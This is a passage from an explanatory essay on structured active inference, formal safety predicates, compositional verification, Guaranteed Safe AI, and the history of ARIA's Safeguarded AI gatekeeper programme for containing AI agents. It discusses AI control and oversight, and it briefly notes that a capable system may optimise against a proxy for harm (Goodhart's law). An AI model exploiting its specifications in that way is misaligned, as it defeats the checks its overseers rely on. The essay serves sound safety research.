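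In the mathematics, every agent has a model of the whole group's interface. Without a manager, the bedroom agent would choose among 4^4 = 256 joint rules, each giving both radiator settings for every pair of observations, instead of the 2^2 = 4 rules for its own radiator. It would then be predicting its companion's behaviour as well as its own.

Nothing described so far makes the agents' predictions compatible. Albarracin and colleagues propose using sheaves for this, which are mathematical structures that record when local pieces of information agree where they overlap. If the agents' models fit together into one, the agents inhabit a shared world and, with suitable models, can share protentions. Otherwise, they disagree about something, and existing sheaf methods might help them reach a consensus. Albarracin and colleagues don't yet apply these methods to active inference agents, and they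 say they offer no specific testable model.

### Agents that rebuild themselves

A manager changes how other agents are connected, but not their interfaces. The person getting on a bicycle needs a new interface, and St Clere Smithe proposes a "meta-agent" for such cases. He first collects all generative models, on all interfaces, into one category. An object is a triple (p, S, ϑ) of an interface p, a set S of hidden states and the maps ϑ that make up the model. An arrow from one model to another is a change of structure, and consists of a wiring between the interfaces and a compatible map between the models.

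The meta-agent's interface has one configuration for each pair of a model and an observation from that model's interface. The actions in that configuration are the arrows leaving the model. The meta-agent therefore predicts what structure it should have and what it will observe, and acts by changing the structure. Taken literally, this definition includes too many models to form a set, so a modeller would need to restrict them.

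In outline, this answers the bicycle question by treating getting on as an arrow from a walker's model to a cyclist's. But the printed definition of an arrow seems too strict for this example. The wiring must match each of the cyclist's actions with one of the walker's, and the cyclist's model must predict the same result for both. If pedalling corresponds to walking and locations keep their meaning, the cyclist's model has to predict that pedalling gets no further than walking. Merging two states that behave alike easily meets the definition's conditions, but gaining a new ability, as the bicycle example requires, does not.

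The paper also has no method for choosing among structures. St Clere Smithe writes that "one might imagine" a meta-agent seeking the structure that best explains its observations, and that planning would mean exploring different structures. He does not explain how the meta-agent would explore them or avoid trying all of them.

Other researchers at VERSES have built an agent that does learn part of its structure. In *AXIOM* (2025), Conor Heins and colleagues describe a game-playing agent made from four mixture models, each of which treats data as coming from one of several components. The first model groups pixels into objects, the second sorts the objects into types, the third describes patterns of motion such as falling, and the fourth predicts how objects interact and what reward follows. When no existing component fits a new piece of data well enough, the agent adds one, up to a fixed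 limit. Every 500 frames it tries merging components of the fourth model and keeps a merger if it lowers expected free energy. By merging several single events, it can learn, for example, that it loses points when a ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

The researchers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps in each of ten simple games and compared it with two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. AXIOM's average score was the highest of the three in six games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in the other two, Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* describes the agent's results as higher or on par in every game. Without merging, the agent's average score fell sharply in some games, from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. In Cross, however, the agent did better without merging, because merging seems to have discouraged exploration.

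AXIOM doesn't use St Clere Smithe's formalism. It can learn about a new kind of object, but it can't acquire a new set of controls, because its designers set it up as a POMDP with the same actions available throughout a game. They also chose its four kinds of model, and name this reliance on engineered assumptions as the main limitation.

In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) propose narrowing the search further, because even ten variables allow more than 10^12 patterns of causal connection. They would fix most of the architecture and search over only four settings: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many independent factors it separates, and how much memory its hidden states carry. The paper reviews earlier results, including AXIOM's, and doesn't test a new system. It also doesn't use the polynomial framework.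 Adding actions to its discrete building blocks turns them into POMDPs. Da Costa and colleagues call learning structure and parameters together at scale the core outstanding challenge, and they note that researchers wrote the model's structure by hand in the robotics and behavioural studies they review.

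## Goals and safety limits written as logical statements

Type-checking doesn't rule out harmful actions, so an agent also needs explicit limits. St Clere Smithe proposes writing these as predicates, which are formal statements that a system or policy may satisfy, such as "the agent never writes to the document". The argument that predicates would make agents safer has five steps, spread across the paper's introduction and appendices.

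| Step | What the paper contains |
|---|---|
| Verify policies against propositions | a definition of policies as chains of arrows, and a remark that categories often come with a logic |
| Write goals and constraints as predicates | a general recipe with one example |
| Judge whether a predicate holds in each interaction context | an analogy with fixed points |
| Let agents pursue goals only after certifying their safety | references to two works led by David Dalrymple |
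| Have managers pass specifications down to lower-level agents | a definition of managers, but no rule for passing anything of this kind |

"Structured Active Inference" constructs only the typed policies and the managers. The rest is expectation, and the wording mostly reflects this. St Clere Smithe writes that the logic of systems "promises" a step towards safe agents, and "expects" it to be crucial for verifiably safe AI.

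### Predicates that travel between models

The method for defining predicates relies on a fibration. Roughly, a fibration assigns each system the predicates one can state about it and provides a way to carry them along maps between systems.

Suppose a detailed model of the document program distinguishes a lock held by Ann from a lock held by Ben, while a coarser model has only the state "locked". Both locks behave alike, so a map from the detailed model to the coarse one can send both to "locked". Through this map, the predicate "the document is locked" on the coarse model becomes "Ann or Ben has locked the document" on the detailed one, an operation logicians call substitution.

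A predicate can be carried forwards in an existential or a universal version. For example, the coarse state "locked" might merge the states "locked by Ann" and "locked by Ben". The existential version of "Ann has locked the document" holds in "locked", because one of the merged states satisfies it. The universal version doesn't, because the lock may be Ben's. The cautious choice is the existential version if Ann's lock is a danger and the universal version if it is a permission. St Clere Smithe notes that a sufficiently rich fibration supports both, but leaves the details to a textbook on categorical logic, which readers have to translate themselves.

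The paper's only example attaches to each generative model its possible priors, which are probability distributions over the hidden states it might start in. Priors can be mapped forwards, so a 15% chance of Ann's lock and a 5% chance of Ben's become a 20% chance of "locked". The reverse isn't possible, because the 20% could be split between Ann and Ben in many ways. The example therefore runs in the opposite direction to substitution, and category theorists would usually call it an opfibration. It also doesn't express a goal, because a prior of this kind describes where the agent thinks it is starting from, not what it should bring about or avoid.

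### Never write

For the document program, a useful predicate such as "never write" is easy to define by hand. Without "write", each configuration has two commands left. If we again ignore the lock, 2^3 = 8 of the 13 valid three-step sequences satisfy the predicate, as do 1,024 of the 10,946 valid ten-step sequences. Four of the controller's six rules also satisfy it.

A designer can also build this predicate into the interface by wiring the document program, y^2 + y^3, into an outer interface, 2y^2. The outer interface offers "wait" and "open" when the document is closed, and "read" and "close" when it is open. Every controller for the outer interface then stays within the limit, so nobody has to check its policy separately.

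Deleting a command is too crude for a limit such as "write only after reading", which 9 of the 13 sequences satisfy. The designer can instead split "opened" into two configurations. An unread document allows "read" and "close", and a document the agent has read allows all three commands. The new interface is 2y^2 + y^3, and some part of the system has to record whether the agent has read the document. Mode-dependence is well suited to limits like this, although St Clere Smithe doesn't give an example of one.

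Goals are harder to check than limits on commands because they depend on what happens after the agent acts. If the agent is 80% confident that the document has no lock, a single "open" achieves the goal "the document opens" with probability 0.8. St Clere Smithe suggests a "fuzzy, quantitative, temporal logic" for statements like this. The truth of such a statement also depends on the interaction context. If the agent works with a colleague's agent that releases its lock on request, the same policy might always succeed.

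Active inference already expresses goals as preferences over outcomes, but preferences make weak limits. A designer could set the preferred probability of an overwritten document to 0.001. If the agent were sure that an action would overwrite the document, this would add −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the action's expected free energy. A large enough expected gain in information could still outweigh that, whereas a predicate would rule out the action.

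### When the parts determine the whole

St Clere Smithe supports the claim about interaction contexts by comparing it to a result about fixed points, the states in which a system stays put. *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) shows how to find the fixed points of a composite system without building the whole system. Each component gets a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output, and each entry counts the states that are fixed under that input and give that output.

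Take two switches that can each be low or high. A low input resets the first switch to low, and a high input leaves it as it is. The second switch stays as it is under a low input and goes to high under a high one. If the first feeds the second, one multiplies their matrices, with "low" before "high" in both rows and columns:

```
1 0     1 1     1 1
1 1  ×  0 1  =  1 2
```

The 2 means that the pair has two steady states with a high output while the outer input stays high. The second switch must be high, but the first can be low or high.

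Spivak proves similar rules for components in parallel and for feedback loops. A steady-state matrix can be much smaller than a full table of the dynamics. For a network of six neurons with three states each and four two-valued inputs, the table has more than 11,000 rows, while the matrix is 16 by 16.

The analogy holds exactly for steady states, because the parts and their wiring determine them. But steady states are not enough to check a rule such as "never write". An agent that overwrites a document and then waits forever reaches a steady state, and so does one that never touches the document. The rule concerns the states and actions a system can reach along the way, and reachability composes less well.

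*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with graphs joined at shared points. To put it in terms of documents, suppose one agent moves files from an inbox to folder 1, and from folder 2 to folder 3. Another moves files from folder 1 to folder 2, and publishes anything in folder 3. When the agents run together, a file can go from the inbox through folders 1, 2 and 3 to publication. But combining the results of separate end-to-end tests would wrongly suggest that incoming files never get published, because the first agent takes them only as far as folder 1 and the second publishes only files that start in folder 3.

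Every path found by combining the separate findings exists, but the method can miss paths. It can therefore show that the agents are able to publish a file, which might be a goal, but not that they will never publish one, which is the form a safety limit takes.

A fuller record of each agent would fix this problem. If it included the first agent's move from folder 2 to folder 3, an inspector could join the moves and find the path. Compositional reasoning about safety is therefore possible, but somebody has to choose what to record about each part, and St Clere Smithe gives no criterion for that choice. Puca and colleagues offer a way to classify what a given record leaves out. Their graph example has exactly one obstruction, and they remove it by changing one of the two parts.

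Passing limits down from a manager raises a similar problem. Suppose the boiler in the two-room flat can't supply both radiators at once. Three of the four combinations of radiator settings are then safe. If each room gets a fixed limit, one radiator has to stay off permanently, which leaves only two combinations. The manager could allow all three by letting the rooms take turns, but Definition B1 gives it a channel only for observations. The designer would have to add a channel for specifications or encode the instruction in an observation.

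### A proof about the model and a fact about the world

Even a complete logic would leave a more serious gap, because a proof about the model protects the document only as far as the model matches the real program. Suppose someone adds the document's contents to the model and proves that the agent never changes them, because in the model only "write" changes them and the agent never issues it. A new release of the program then starts saving automatically on closing, and the agent overwrites a colleague's changes by issuing "close". The proof is still correct about the generative model, but its conclusion is false of the generative process, which is the real program.

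Active inference makes this gap harder to notice, because the agent also plans with its generative model. If the model wrongly treats closing as harmless, a bad plan can look both attractive and safe. An agent that learns or rebuilds its model would also need a new proof after each relevant change.

The example also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong predicate. The agent obeyed "never write" throughout, but "never change the contents" is closer to what the colleague wanted. The original model cannot express that second predicate, because its only hidden states are *free*, *locked* and *opened*.

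Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of the works that St Clere Smithe cites, offer a reply. They would equip an AI system with a guarantee made from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

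The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system was built or whether people can interpret it. The world model behind the guarantee can therefore be separate from the agent's own and audited by experts. In structured active inference, this would mean checking the controller against a second model, so one mistake would be less likely to affect both the plan and the check.

The world model can still be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues include that possibility in the bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in the world with probability at least

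(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 99.7% for three steps but only 37% for a thousand. To keep it at 99% for a thousand steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult when the error comes from something like an unannounced software release.

Where probabilities are hard to estimate, as with human behaviour, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and verifying that the specification holds for all of them. For example, a world model for the document could let the colleague lock it at any time. The specification "never write" would still hold, but "the document opens" would fail because the colleague might never release the lock.

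Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict where human behaviour is involved. Their second reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

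They also acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. On their scale from 0 to 7, "never write" would be at about level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. In between are cases such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which requires a definition of harm and a world model that predicts what people will do with the advice. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary use but fail once a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to go further. Expected free energy, by contrast, is a quantity to minimise and doesn't come with a point at which the agent has done enough.

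### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The other work St Clere Smithe cites is the plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The mathematician John Baez, in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), described its basic idea as a mathematical box for "a powerful genie". The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper is the closest practical counterpart to goals gated behind a safety certificate.

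The plan changed within months. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose frontier models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team to develop the programme's machine learning seemed much less valuable. ARIA therefore stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, all but a few of the teams designing mathematical formalisms had left the main project. The remaining work included software for programming with category theory, and a general theory of building systems from parts, led by David Jaz Myers, who also wrote the draft textbook that St Clere Smithe cites for categorical systems theory.

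Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. One is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million set aside for machine learning into mathematical tools. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

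According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gate offers little protection when people can get powerful systems without going through it. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme therefore still includes category theory, but its emphasis has moved from gating AI agents to verifying what they produce.

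The new thesis describes possible certificates more specifically than St Clere Smithe's paper does. Ammann wants AI to do the hard work of finding certificates, and a small trusted program to check them. One kind uses a supermartingale, which in its simplest form gives every state a risk score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every forbidden state and must never rise on average while the agent follows its policy. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is then no higher than the starting state's score, so a starting score of 0.01 guarantees a risk of at most 1%. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

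### Tools from 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply related mathematics to programs and AI agents. One of them, *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026), separates an "intelligence phase", in which a user and a language model design a workflow, from an "execution phase", in which agents carry it out. Wang describes both phases with categories and with algebras of parallel processes, including a notion of when two processes behave alike. Separating the phases would help with verification, since an inspector could check a finished workflow before it runs. But none of the chapters, which cover transformers, agents and workflows, is about goals or safety specifications. An active inference agent also doesn't fit the two phases neatly, because it can choose a new rule after every observation.

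*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* comes much closer to what St Clere Smithe needs. It adds a contract to a polynomial interface, with a precondition on each input and a postcondition on the resulting output. For the document controller, the input is an observation and the output is a command, so "never write" becomes the postcondition that the command is not "write". The main theorem is that if each component in a wiring diagram meets its contract, assuming the components it calls meet theirs, one can combine the proofs for the components into a proof for the whole. The framework is fully formalised in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs.

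The diagrams in this theorem are trees, in which each component calls the ones below it and waits for their answers. The two agents passing files back and forth between folders don't fit that pattern directly. A separate part of the framework covers machines with memory, and can be used to prove that a property of the stored data always holds if it holds at the start and after every change.

These machines produce one output and one next state for each input. St Clere Smithe's controllers are also deterministic, even though their states are probability distributions, so the method could in principle verify their rules. The generative models are not deterministic, so proving that the document opens with probability at least 0.8, or that the agent overwrites it with probability at most 0.01, would require extending the contracts to probabilities and working out how the bounds combine when agents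 are wired together.
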